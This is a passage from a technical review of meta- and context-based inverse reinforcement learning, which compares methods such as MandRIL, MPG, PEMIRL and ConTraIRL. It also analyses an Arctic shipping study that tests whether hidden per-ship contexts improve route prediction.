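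This last property is useful for IRL because demonstrations leave much of the reward undetermined. Suppose every training task penalises collisions, but the demonstrations of a new task never pass an obstacle. Nothing in those demonstrations would lead an IRL method that starts from random weights to penalise collisions, whereas MandRIL's starting reward may already do so.

The equivalence is only approximate for MandRIL, because the maximum-entropy loss isn't quadratic and the reward is a deep network. Xu and colleagues call the Gaussian interpretation a coarse approximation. MandRIL also returns a single reward with no measure of uncertainty, whereas PEMIRL's inference network returns a distribution over contexts.

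### New objects and new houses

Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL in SpriteWorld, a grid of 400 squares that the reward network receives as an image. Each task uses three small pictures, or sprites, from the game StarCraft, one as the goal and two as obstacles. The penalty is 8 for crossing an obstacle, 2 for a grass square and 1 for a dirt square. The learner adapts its reward to demonstrations in one arrangement of the sprites, then has to plan in a new arrangement of the same sprites, where a reward that fitted only the demonstrated path would fail.

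They meta-trained on 1,000 tasks built from 100 sprites and tested on 32 other tasks. Some test tasks recombined familiar sprites, while others used sprites that never appeared in meta-training, which counts as extrapolation because sprites have no natural order. MandRIL did best in both settings when demonstrations were few. IRL from random weights caught up at about 20 demonstrations. Pre-training on the average of all the tasks was worse than starting from random weights, as the junction example suggests it could be.

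The test with new sprites is encouraging but narrow. It used only five new sprites, all from the same game, and kept the penalties and the roles of goal and obstacle from training. The learner therefore had to link a kind of reward from training to a new sprite, and the new demonstrations included that sprite. A new kind of goal would have been a harder test.

The second set of tests used simulated houses. The agent either walks to an object or room, or fetches an object and carries it somewhere. The reward network sees panoramic images in which each pixel is labelled with one of 61 object classes. Xu and colleagues meta-trained on 1,004 tasks, then tested on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 tasks in new houses, with five demonstrations for each test task. The table shows success rates.

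| Method | Same houses: fetch | Same houses: walk | Same houses: all | New houses: fetch | New houses: walk | New houses: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 77.3% | 56.3% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| IRL from random weights | 42.4% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 48.1% | 89.9% | 76.5% |
| IRL pre-trained on the average task | 37.3% | 83.7% | 60.8% | 38.3% | 89.7% | 73.3% |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0% | 35.3% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 34.6% | 25.3% |
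| Behavioural cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 12.0% | 9.4% |

MandRIL's overall scores look too high. Judging from the overall scores of IRL from random weights, about 49% of the tasks in the same houses and 32% of those in new houses were fetching tasks, and the other baselines' scores give similar shares. With these shares, MandRIL would score about 72% overall in the same houses and 80% in new ones. Its lead over IRL from random weights would shrink from 12 points to about 6 in the same houses, and from 6 to about 3 in new ones. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, so the scores for each kind of task are more reliable.

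On fetching tasks, MandRIL's lead was 9.9 points in the same houses and 8.2 in new ones, so most of the benefit carried over. On walking tasks, the lead was small in both. Each new house contained the same 61 classes of object in a new layout, and the learner received both its map and five demonstrations inside it, so the result is closer to recombining familiar elements than to extrapolation.

### Pulling rewards towards a common mean

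Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the prior directly into the loss. They fit a separate weight vector θᵢ to each task and penalise its distance from the mean θ̄ of all the tasks' current weights. Each gradient step moves θᵢ in the direction

F(τᵢ) − F(πᵢ) − λ(θᵢ − θ̄),

where F(τᵢ) is the demonstrations' average feature count and F(πᵢ) is the model's. Without the last term this is ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The last term corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on θ̄, and a larger λ makes the prior narrower.

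They tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Under reward A, silver is valuable and gold is neutral. Reward B reverses this, and under reward A+B both are valuable. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations for each of two rewards and between 1 and 100 for the third. It had no information about what each square contained, so it had to learn a separate reward value for every square.

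With two demonstrations of the third reward, the regularised method found a near-optimal policy in all five runs. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 demonstrations even in its best run. Pooling all the demonstrations worked for A+B, because a policy that is good for A or B is also good for A+B, but it never scored above zero on A or B.

This is a small example of extrapolation from a few demonstrations. None of the three rewards lies between the other two. For example, B and A+B both value gold, while A doesn't. Every method failed on A without demonstrations from A, and on B without demonstrations from B. One or two demonstrations were enough to correct the values of gold and silver, since the mean was already right about dirt, grass and lava. But the learned numbers are for individual squares, so they would be useless on a different grid.

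The strength of the penalty mattered when demonstrations were scarce. Results were best with λ = 0.1 and varied widely from run to run at both λ = 0.01 and λ = 1. With 20 demonstrations, all the settings did well.

### Adversarial IRL in the inner loop

Gleave and Habryka also wanted a method for continuous states and unknown dynamics. Penalising the distance between the weights of two neural networks makes less sense there, because a small change in one weight can alter the reward a lot and a large change in another can barely affect it. They turned to Reptile, a cheaper relative of MAML. The learner starts from weights φ, runs N steps of adversarial IRL on one task to reach θ_N, and then moves the starting point part of the way there:

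φ ← φ + α(θ_N − φ).

The method meta-learns a starting point for adversarial IRL without computing second derivatives. It was tested on a simulated car in a valley with a flag on each of two hills, where one flag earns 100 points and the other loses 100. When the correct flag was always on the same side, the method worked, but so did ordinary adversarial IRL, so meta-learning had little to improve. When the correct flag was marked by colour and its side changed at random, ordinary adversarial IRL was unreliable even with 100 demonstrations. The meta-learned version failed too, because its inner loop made no consistent progress that a better starting point could speed up.

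Gleave and Habryka suspect that adversarial IRL struggles when the expert's best behaviour takes two distinct forms, such as driving left in some episodes and right in others. They also found that the learned reward often worked only for the policy trained alongside it, and a new policy trained on that reward failed from most random starts. However, Fu and colleagues, and later Yu and colleagues, successfully trained new policies on their learned rewards.

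Gleave and Habryka suggested meta-learning the policy along with the reward. In *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks* (2021), Wang, Li and Chan did this for simulated lane changes. They meta-trained on 3,000 demonstrations each of conservative and neutral driving, then adapted to aggressive driving with 5 to 50 demonstrations. About 10 were enough for a high success rate. The adapted model also matched the expert's top speeds and accelerations more closely than a pre-trained model or one trained from scratch did.

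Aggressive driving lies beyond neutral driving on the scale from cautious to bold, so this experiment tests few-shot extrapolation, though with only one new style. Wang and colleagues evaluated the adapted policy but didn't freeze the reward and train a new policy on it, so the test doesn't show whether their method avoids the overfitting that Gleave and Habryka found.

### Splitting the reward for a single target task

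Most of MandRIL's training prepares it for many possible tasks, whereas Liu and Zhang's MPG learns a reward for one target task and uses demonstrations of other tasks as supporting evidence. MPG's reward is a discriminator's output plus a bonus, λ[p(sₜ) − p(sₜ₊₁)], for moving closer to states that the expert visited.

The distance p is learned from the agent's own practice. The learner sets p to 0 at demonstrated states and pushes it as high as possible elsewhere, subject to

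p(sₜ) ≤ p(sₜ₊₁) + ζ

for every step the agent has taken. A state three steps from the expert's path can therefore have a distance of at most 3ζ. If the agent later finds a two-step route, the limit falls to 2ζ. With the published settings of λ = 100 and ζ = 0.001, each step towards the expert's path earns about 0.1.

When Liu and Zhang removed the related tasks, performance in most environments fell to about the level of p alone, so the discriminator helps mainly because of those tasks. In block stacking, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four helped, but increasing it to eight brought no further improvement.

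MPG's 81.2% success rate is an average over a maze, block stacking, and seven manipulation tasks such as opening a drawer. The learner had 2 to 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each related task. The comparison behind the 24.7-point lead is demanding because Liu and Zhang chose the best baseline separately for each task. The best single baseline, a cloned policy that takes a demonstration as input, averaged 40.7%.

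MPG's lead also varied widely between tasks, from 47 points for opening a door to only 6 for locking one, where the margins of error overlap. In the maze, MPG was 2 points behind. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, MPG averaged 85% on five tasks, compared with 70% for three simpler methods, so its advantage is largest when demonstrations are scarce.

MPG gives up some of the usual benefits of IRL. It needs a lot of practice, and Liu and Zhang note that its reward can't be reused to train a new policy from scratch, because the reward and the policy develop together. It would therefore fail a reward transfer test. MPG also doesn't avoid context altogether, since its discriminator encodes the demonstration much as PEMIRL's inference network does, but MPG keeps training the discriminator on the target task.

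### What a context variable adds, and what it rules out

The methods differ most clearly in what they need once a new task arrives:

| Method | Demonstrations of the new task | Work needed to obtain its reward |
|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL | 1 | One pass through the inference network |
| MandRIL | 5 in the houses | Up to 10 gradient steps, each of which solves the MDP |
| Regularised IRL | 1 or 2 on the small grid | A run of IRL, which solves the MDP at every step |
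| Meta-learned adversarial IRL for driving | About 10 | 10 rounds of adversarial training |
| MPG | 2 to 25 | Full reinforcement learning in the new task |

The methods can't be ranked by how many demonstrations they used, because they were tested on different tasks. But a context variable may need fewer demonstrations because there is less to infer. PEMIRL's context had three entries in its standard tests, so one demonstration has to determine only three numbers. Gradient descent has to set every weight in the reward network, so the initial weights must supply the information that the demonstrations don't. PEMIRL can also learn from unsorted demonstrations, while MandRIL and regularised IRL need to know which demonstrations belong to the same task.

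Inferring a context also takes much less computation because it involves no planning, and PEMIRL's policy can use the inferred context immediately if the dynamics haven't changed.

But gradient steps have the advantage when the new task is far from the training tasks. Once training ends, a context variable can select only rewards from the family that the network has learned. Suppose the training drivers differed only in how rushed they were, and a new driver also avoids tunnels. No value of the context variable can represent this preference, however many detours the driver demonstrates. Gradient steps can lower the reward for tunnels after the first detour, because they can reach any reward the network can represent.

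Some direct evidence from IRL comes from SpriteWorld, where Xu and colleagues also trained two networks that took the demonstrations as an extra input and adapted without gradient steps. Both fitted the arrangement used in the demonstrations but did poorly in new arrangements, with familiar sprites as well as new ones. This result is a weak test of how distance from the training tasks affects adaptation, because the networks already did poorly on tasks close to them.

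The clearest evidence comes from agents that learn from rewards instead of demonstrations. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) compares MAML with two context-based methods, RL² and VariBAD. In one test, agents trained on goals in one quarter of a circle and then had to reach goals in a different quarter. In a second test, a simulated cheetah had to run at speeds outside its training range. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained from scratch on the new task, and 0 means it did no better than an untrained agent.

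| Method | New quarter of the circle | New range of speeds |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.00 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| RL², weights updated | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| VariBAD, weights updated | 0.91 | 0.99 |

With fixed weights, the context-based agents did no better than untrained ones, and on the circle they did worse. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020) likewise reports that inferring a context is efficient on familiar kinds of task but ineffective on unfamiliar ones. However, Xiong and colleagues' gradient methods had up to 2 million steps to adapt in these two tests and still only approached the performance of training from scratch.

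Adapting by gradient steps also requires informative data. When the agents received a reward only near the goal, MAML scored 0.00 because it kept searching the quarter it was trained on. A demonstration would remove much of this difficulty by showing where the goal is. Without one, MandRIL has only its starting reward, which succeeded in about a fifth to a quarter of the house tasks. A method with an observed context, such as COIRL, can at least compute a reward for a new context before anyone has acted in it.

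The two approaches can be combined, as the last two rows of the table show. One could infer a context first and then update the weights, but it is difficult to know when to update them. Xiong and colleagues found that updating the weights could slightly reduce performance on familiar tasks, and their agents could not detect that a task was unfamiliar.

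## A controlled test of hidden context in Arctic shipping

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew that goals varied because they had varied them on purpose. They can't be sure of this with records of real behaviour. Two ships may take different routes because their captains weigh risk differently, or only because one of them met more ice. In August 2026, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues tested whether inferring a hidden context for each ship helps to explain real voyages through the Canadian Arctic, and found that it made the predictions worse.

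### Three rewards for the same ships

The data are the tracked positions of 202 cargo ships and tankers on 3,186 voyages, from July to October of each year from 2016 to 2024. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells about 7 km across. At each step a ship stays in its cell or moves to one of up to six neighbours, and the voyage ends at its destination. Twenty features describe the state: five for ice, wind, waves and temperature, six for the ship's position and the way to its destination, and nine for fixed attributes of the ship taken from a registry.

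They compared three models:

- The linear reward is one weighted sum of the features, shared by all ships and fitted by maximum causal entropy IRL.
- The shared non-linear reward is one neural network for all ships, trained adversarially as in AIRL.
- The context reward uses the same kind of network but adds eight numbers for each ship. As in PEMIRL, an inference network computes them from demonstrations, here three other voyages by the same ship.

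Researchers usually compare a method like PEMIRL with a linear reward. The PEMIRL reward is non-linear and also has a context, so if it performs better, either difference could be the reason. The shared non-linear reward has the same architecture, optimiser, training budget and 1,000 training voyages as the context reward, so the two differ only in the context and the objective that trains it.

No ship appears in both training and testing. The models learned from 134 ships, and the main test used 41 others. These 41 sailed the same waters in the same seasons as the training ships, so the test measures interpolation to new ships.

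### What the percentages mean

The main measure is log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a ship's actual next move, averaged over about 62,000 test decisions. The exponential of this average is the geometric mean of those probabilities, which indicates the typical probability a model assigns to the actual move.

| Model | Log-likelihood per decision | Typical probability of the actual move | Log-likelihood, each ship weighted equally |
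|---|---|---|---|
| Random valid move | −1.90 | 15.0% | |
| Linear reward | −1.76 | 17.3% | −1.85 |
| Shared non-linear reward | −1.49 | 22.5% | −1.44 |
| Context reward | −1.62 | 19.8% | −1.62 |

The reported percentages are relative changes in these probabilities, so going from 17.3% to 22.5% is a gain of 30.3%. The 50.9% in the study's abstract comes from the last column, which weights every ship equally, regardless of its number of voyages, and where exp(−1.441 + 1.852) is about 1.51. Adding the context lowers the probability by 16.5% in that column and by 12% when averaged over decisions.

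A few ships account for much of the gap between 30.3% and 50.9%. On the ship where the linear reward did worst, it averaged −5.04, compared with −1.51 for the non-linear reward. That ship contributes about a fifth of the gain in the last column. Still, the non-linear reward did better on 36 of the 41 ships.

Without the middle model, the study would have reported a 26% gain for PEMIRL over the linear reward, and readers would probably have attributed it to the context. The ranking of the three models stayed the same when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues tested on later months, inferred the context from each ship's earliest voyages, or excluded voyages that reached the 512-step limit.

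### Other measures give a different order

Log-likelihood evaluates one move at a time, as action matching did for sepsis doses. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also used each reward to generate whole routes between the start and end of test voyages. The linear reward was the worst of the three at predicting moves, but it produced the most realistic routes. Its routes were 77% as long as the real ones and 45.6 km from them at the farthest point. The two non-linear rewards produced routes 12 to 14 times as long as the real ones. Their results were nearly identical, so the context didn't cause the extra length.

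This disagreement is possible because each prediction in a one-step score starts from the ship's real position, whereas errors compound over a whole route, as they do in behavioural cloning. In the six examples that Vaidheeswaran and colleagues plotted, the linear reward's routes were also flawed, following the right corridor but never reaching the destination.

The third measure tested reward transfer. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues froze each reward, trained a new policy on it, and counted how often that policy reached the destination on test voyages. A policy that moves at random gets there 8.9% of the time. The table includes three more models from the same study.

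| Source of the reward | Log-likelihood per decision | Destinations reached by a new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| Shared non-linear reward | −1.49 | 59.1% |
| Context reward | −1.62 | 59.2% |
| AIRL with Fu and colleagues' shaping term | −1.43 | 80.9% |
| GAIL's discriminator | −1.38 | 61.7% |
| Original PEMIRL code | −1.29 | 35.0% |

Including the context made no difference to transfer on average, but results varied more between training runs with it (±5.2 points) than without it (±1.1). Splitting off a shaping term, as Fu and colleagues proposed, helped far more. The linear reward did badly because arriving ends the voyage, so the new policy could collect more reward by staying in a high-reward cell. It reached 38.5% of destinations early in training, but that rate fell as it got better at collecting reward.

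The policy trained alongside the context reward reached only 4.2% of destinations, far fewer than a new policy trained on the same reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) report the opposite failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, where they learned rewards for a simulated cheetah from comparisons between pairs of short runs. When they trained the original policy more between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but new policies trained on the frozen reward ran worse. They suspect that the comparisons then covered mostly good runs, which left the reward unreliable for a policy that has just started training.

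Theory also gives little reason to expect the measures to agree. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a low enough error on test data guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions under which optimising the learned reward can produce a very bad one. This happens mainly because the new policy visits situations that are rare in the data.

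The transfer test in the Arctic study was mild because the dynamics didn't change. Even GAIL's discriminator, which is useless as a reward once fully trained, did about as well as the non-linear rewards, presumably because its training hadn't fully converged. The features also include the distance and direction to the destination, so a rough reward may be enough to guide a ship there.

### Why the context didn't help

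The network did use the context. Changing the context alone altered the reward 60% as much as changing the state and action did. But the context mostly repeated information the shared reward already had as input. A linear regression on a ship's eight context numbers explained 63% of the variance in its nine registry attributes.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues then examined how ships differ, describing each voyage by its straightness, rate of turning, average speed, variation in speed and time spent loitering. Ship identity explained 33% of the variance in these measures, which seems to be a good case for including a context variable. To find which measures differed between ships, they divided each measure's variance between ships by its variance among voyages of the same ship. The ratio was 2.47 for average speed but at most 0.38 for straightness and turning, so ships followed similar paths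 at different speeds.

Even the differences in speed seem to come largely from the routes. Grouping voyages by origin and destination gave a ratio of 2.45 over all measures, compared with 0.83 for grouping by ship. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues subtracted each route's average, the ratio for ships fell from 1.03 to 0.23 over all measures, and from 3.66 to 0.44 for speed alone. Their explanation is that the same corridor is quick in open water and slow in heavy ice. The shared reward receives both location and ice as features, so it can represent these effects without the ship's identity as an input.

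The drop probably overstates the role of the route. The calculation used 330 voyages on 82 routes, or about four per route. If one ship made most of the voyages on a route, subtracting the route's average also removed much of what was particular to that ship.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues preregistered only one analysis, a feature-hiding test. They removed the nine registry attributes from the state to test whether the context could make up for the missing information. It did not. With each ship weighted equally, the shared reward scored −1.38 and the context reward −1.57, almost exactly the same gap as before.

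This test is less favourable to hidden context than it appears. The shared reward scored no worse without the attributes than with them (−1.44), so they evidently did little to help predict the route, and inferring a context could recover little. A stronger test would hide a fixed property of the ship that the shared reward does worse without.

The linear reward did get worse, falling from −1.76 to −1.90 per decision, the same as random moves. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues argue that a loss of useful information can't explain this. A ship's attributes are constant during a voyage, so in a linear reward they add the same amount to every step. Their proof that this amount cancels out holds only if all routes have the same number of steps. In their model the voyage ends on arrival, so a bonus on every step favours long routes and a penalty favours short ones. The attributes may well have affected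 the linear reward in this way, serving as a crude observed context.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues found a similar result in the Gulf of St. Lawrence, which they treat as ice-free, using 3,223 voyages by 603 ships in 2024. The linear reward scored −1.37, the shared non-linear reward −1.29 and PEMIRL's context reward −1.42. Non-linearity gained only 8.5%, and adding context lost 12.8%, which put PEMIRL below the linear reward. They had predicted that non-linearity would help less where there is no ice. However, they had no weather or ice data for this region, so the shorter list of features could also explain the smaller gain. The replication used a single training run.

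### Would the method have found a hidden preference?

A negative result is weak evidence about captains' preferences if the method couldn't have detected them. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues therefore tested the method on voyages they simulated on the same map with known preferences.

In the first check, some of 40 simulated ships preferred northern corridors and the others southern ones. The shared reward predicted moves better than the context reward at all five strengths of preference. But even at the greatest strength, a policy given each ship's true preference scored only 0.031 higher in log-likelihood per decision than a single policy for all ships. Few places on the map offer a choice between corridors, so the preference barely affects an average over all decisions.

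In the second check, ships favoured certain compass directions. Knowing a ship's true style improved the score by 0.133 per decision, about as much as adding context had lowered it in the real data. The context reward still scored worse than the shared one (−1.60 against −1.48), and a classifier predicted the style from the inferred context no better than chance. These checks used one training run and ten test ships, but they show that PEMIRL missed a hidden preference that would have improved its predictions.

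The Arctic study is therefore good evidence that, for predicting routes, this version of PEMIRL isn't worth adding to a shared reward, but it is much weaker evidence that captains have no hidden preferences.

The poor result may be partly due to the version of the method tested. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues found the information term from Yu and colleagues unstable on their map, so they made changes to stabilise it, including setting its weight to 0.01. Raising the weight to 0.1 in the compass test improved the score by about 0.06, but the method still did worse than the shared reward.

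They also ran the original PEMIRL code with as few changes as possible. Its log-likelihood of −1.29 was the best of any model that learned a reward. This is weak evidence that inferring context helped, because the original objective also trains the policy to copy the demonstrations, and plain behavioural cloning scored slightly higher, at −1.26. The inferred contexts also lost most of their variation during training. Transfer was unreliable. New policies reached 35% of destinations on average, with a standard deviation of 24 points between runs. In one run they reached only 9.3%, about the same as random moves.

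### Deciding whether a hidden context is needed

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues turned their analysis into a diagnostic that others can apply to their own data:

1. Describe each episode by a few measures and calculate how much they vary between demonstrators.
2. Identify the measures in which the demonstrators differ.
3. Recalculate the differences after accounting for observed conditions, such as the route and the weather.
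4. If the differences largely disappear, use a flexible shared reward. If they persist, try a hidden context.
5. Compare the context model with the same model without a context, on whole trajectories and reward transfer as well as on single actions.
6. Examine the learned context. Check that it varies between demonstrators and affects the reward, then test whether it contains more than the observed features do.

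The first four steps take little effort because they require no IRL. But Vaidheeswaran and colleagues devised the analysis behind them after the main experiments, and they have no example in which a context chosen using the diagnostic then helps. Their simulated voyages suggest a further step: planting a known preference in the data and checking whether the method recovers it. It is also useful to calculate how much a model would gain from knowing the true preference, since a gain of 0.031 is hard to detect even with a good method.

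### Speed, history and changing aims

The second step of the diagnostic reveals a limit of the study. Ships differed most in speed, but the models predicted only the direction of travel, so even a context that perfectly captured a captain's preference for speed would have barely improved the predictions. *Inverse Control Constrained Optimization of Vessel Speed Decisions Under Environmental Risk* (Pant, 2026) does treat speed as a decision. In its model of Arctic shipping, putting more weight on ice risk fairly consistently lowered the optimal speed, while putting more weight on the risk to whales changed it little. It is still unknown whether a hidden context for each ship would help predict speed.

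Some differences in behaviour may also not belong in the reward. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that travellers can differ in their rewards, beliefs, constraints or consistency of choice, and warns against combining all of these in one neural embedding. A ship may detour around thick ice because it can't break through or because its captain dislikes thick ice, but only in the second case could the captain be persuaded to go straight on.

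A fixed context also can't represent aims that change during a voyage. Two sequence models without any reward, which used the earlier moves of the same voyage, predicted moves far better than every IRL method in the study, with log-likelihoods of −0.82 and −0.93. Part of their advantage probably comes from the ship's current heading, which can be inferred from earlier moves but isn't among the twenty features, because ships tend to hold their course. The rest could come from changes of plan during the voyage.

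Changing aims are easier to see in animals. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied ten thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points, where a port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Their model switches between several rewards, with a probability that depends on the mouse's location. The hidden variable is strictly a mode, not a context, because it changes within an episode. With three modes, the model learned separate rewards for seeking water, returning to the entrance and exploring. It predicted held-out behaviour better than a model with a single fixed reward.

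Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, used a recurrent network to infer the current aim from the mouse's whole history. They raised the log-likelihood on the same data from −0.73 to −0.65. But at each step their network receives the action the model is supposed to predict, which may inflate this score.

The mouse studies suggest that a hidden variable can help when it tracks changes within an episode, but neither study has a control as strict as the one in the Arctic study. A mode that depends on the past gives the model a memory. In both comparisons, the single reward depended only on the current state and action, so some of the gain may come from memory rather than from having several goals. The held-out stretches of behaviour also came from the same ten mice as the training data.

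### Individual differences in drivers and chatbot users

Two other recent tests on real data looked for stable differences between people. For *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 975 hours of everyday driving by 465 people in 115 models of car. As in the Arctic study, much of the apparent variation between individuals came from conditions. The situation, speed and vehicle explained 29% to 60% of the variance in simple measures of behaviour, but some personal style remained. They used a network to judge whether two one-minute recordings, from the same model of car in similar conditions, came from the same driver. It ranked a same-driver pair above a different-driver pair about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

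That style helped little with prediction. Giving a model a few minutes of a new driver's past driving reduced its error in predicting the next five seconds by only 0.8%, and the representation that was best at recognising drivers didn't reduce the error at all. These models predict motion without inferring a reward, but the result shows that people can differ in a consistent, measurable way even when a personal context adds little to a forecast.

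Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran a closer equivalent of the Arctic comparison, using ratings of chatbot answers. They gave every user a reward made of a part shared by everyone and a personal part:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u).

e(x, y) is a language model's numerical description of answer y to prompt x, V is a matrix that all users share, w̄ contains the shared weights, and δ_u contains the adjustments for user u. Setting every δ_u to zero gives the matched control. On one dataset of 200 users, removing the adjustments this way changed accuracy on held-out pairs of answers by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same for users with more than 200 rated pairs. For new users, adjustments learned from five pairs made predictions about 1.2 points worse, because they mostly fitted noise.

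Eldagla and colleagues also ran a positive control, which their method passed and PEMIRL failed in the Arctic study. In synthetic data with planted preferences, a user's own reward was about 40 points more accurate than another user's. When they planted two opposing preferences in a second real dataset, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Their method can therefore detect strong personal preferences with the amount of data available. This makes its failure to find any in the original ratings more informative than PEMIRL's failure with the ships. It could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the language model's description of an answer doesn't capture.

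## Rewards for unseen pairings of goal and dynamics

A learner may have seen each part of a context in training but never the parts together. For example, a robot might have demonstrations of walking left with a broken leg and of walking right with all its legs working, and then have to walk right with the broken leg. Few experiments so far have tested this kind of recombination. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues trained their calibrated features separately, but on states that already contained every combination. Yu and colleagues disabled the ant's legs only after training, so PEMIRL had no training data from the disabled ant.

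*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) directly tests recombination of goals and dynamics. The context is a pair (d, g), where d is the dynamics, such as which of a robot's legs work, and g is the goal, such as the direction to move in. The method, also called ConTraIRL, uses a separate network for each part of the context to form a factored representation.

### Seen apart but never together

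The pairs with full demonstrations are the source contexts. A new pair, called a target context, is source-supported if its dynamics occur in one source context and its goal occurs in another. The smallest benchmark, a simulated swimmer, has six pairs:

| Working joints | Swim forward | Swim backward |
|---|---|---|
| Joint 1 only | target | source |
| Joint 2 only | source | target |
| All joints | target | source |

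The source contexts include swimming backward with joint 1 alone and swimming forward with joint 2 alone, so swimming forward with joint 1 alone is source-supported. The ant has 14 sets of working legs and four directions, which make 44 source and 12 target contexts. The cheetah and the two-legged walker each have nine source and three target contexts, which combine one or both working legs with running or walking, forward or backward.

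For each source context, the learner receives the states, but not the actions, from one expert trajectory. It also receives some states from one expert trajectory in each target context. Gui and colleagues call these states anchors. In the main experiments, they are a random 20% of the trajectory. The target pairs are therefore new only in that the learner never gets a complete demonstration of them.

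### A reward made of two similarities

The dynamics encoder Φ_d takes a state and the dynamics label and returns four numbers. The goal encoder Φ_g takes a state and the goal label and returns two. Each output is a vector of length at most 1. The environment also assigns every state to one of 20 phases, which are stages of the behaviour such as standing, walking and running. The reward in phase k is

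R(s, d, g, k) = Φ_d(s, d) · z_d(k) + Φ_g(s, g) · z_g(k).

Here z_d(k) is the average of Φ_d over expert states with dynamics d in phase k, across all goals, and z_g(k) is the average of Φ_g over expert states with goal g in that phase, across all dynamics. The first term measures how much the learner moves like experts with the same dynamics, and the second measures how much it moves like experts with the same goal.

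As a made-up example, suppose each encoder outputs two numbers and the swimmer has to go forward with joint 1. The expert averages are (0.9, 0) for joint 1 and (0, 0.8) for forward, and neither requires an expert who swam forward with joint 1. The reward is the sum of each average's dot product with the matching encoding of the state. A state with dynamics encoding (0.8, 0.3) and goal encoding (0.2, 0.9) therefore earns 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44. If the swimmer turns round and its goal encoding becomes (0.2, −0.9), the reward drops to 0.72 − 0.72 = 0.

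Two contrastive losses, which compare examples with one another, train the encoders. The first compares pairs of expert states. For Φ_d, two states match if they share the same dynamics and the same phase. If their encodings are z and z′, the loss is

- 1 − z · z′ for a match
- max(0, z · z′ − 0.1) otherwise.

A similarity of 0.7 thus gives a loss of 0.3 if the states match and 0.6 if they don't. Many matching pairs have different goals, so Φ_d has to leave out the goal to give them similar representations. For Φ_g, the roles of goal and dynamics are reversed.

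The second loss separates experts from the learner. It takes the encodings a and b of two expert states and the encodings ℓᵢ of several learner states, all from the same phase and with the same dynamics (or, for Φ_g, the same goal):

−log [ exp(a · b / τ) / ( exp(a · b / τ) + Σᵢ exp(a · ℓᵢ / τ) ) ], with τ = 0.07.

The loss is low when the two experts resemble each other more than either resembles the learner. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase R, which makes it more like the experts. These objectives oppose each other as in adversarial IRL, with the two encoders serving as the discriminator.

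Gui and colleagues plotted the encodings and found that Φ_d groups states by dynamics and mixes the goals, while Φ_g groups them by goal and mixes the dynamics. The grouping is weak evidence of learning, because each encoder receives the label it groups by. The mixing is more informative, because the state often reveals the factor that the encoder mixes.

### How much the phase labels give away

Without phases, the first loss would pull together an ant that is just starting and one at full speed because they have the same working legs. The rules that assign phases combine quantities such as joint positions, velocities and elapsed time, and they differ between bodies because a three-legged run looks different from a four-legged one. Someone therefore has to know in advance what each phase looks like for each body. This is a lot of prior knowledge for a method that is supposed to infer the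 goal, although the competing methods received the same labels. Gui and colleagues list the need for comparable phases as a limitation, especially for behaviour that is cyclic or varies in length.

In the first version of the paper, a state's phase was the fraction of the episode that had elapsed, and removing it lowered the scores by 0.06 to 0.11. The main results in the two versions are identical to two decimals even though the versions define phase differently, so it is unclear which definition produced them.

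The dynamics labels are easier to do without. Gui and colleagues clustered the experts' joint positions and matched the clusters to bodies by having each body take random actions. This recovered the correct label for 95.6% of trajectories.

### What the theorem and corollary prove

The theorem uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a fixed phase, let T_d be this distance between the expert's and the learner's states under the same dynamics, and T_g the distance under the same goal. Let G be the largest gap in average reward between expert and learner that any two encoders could produce. Gui and colleagues prove that

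(T_d + T_g) / 4 ≤ G ≤ 2(T_d + T_g).

If G is 0.1, the two distances add up to at most 0.4. A policy that closes the gap completely visits the same states as the experts, in the same proportions. The comparison is within each phase, however, so the theorem doesn't limit how long a policy stays in one phase before moving to the next.

A lemma connects G to the second loss by a first-order approximation, which is accurate when all the exponents are close together. With τ = 0.07, similarities between −1 and 1 become exponents between about −14 and 14, so the approximation may be inaccurate in practice.

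The corollary extends the result to target contexts under three assumptions. The target must be source-supported. Each encoder must ignore the other factor and track the phase exactly. Some policy in the target context must match the source experts for both factors at once. Optimising the reward then yields such a policy.

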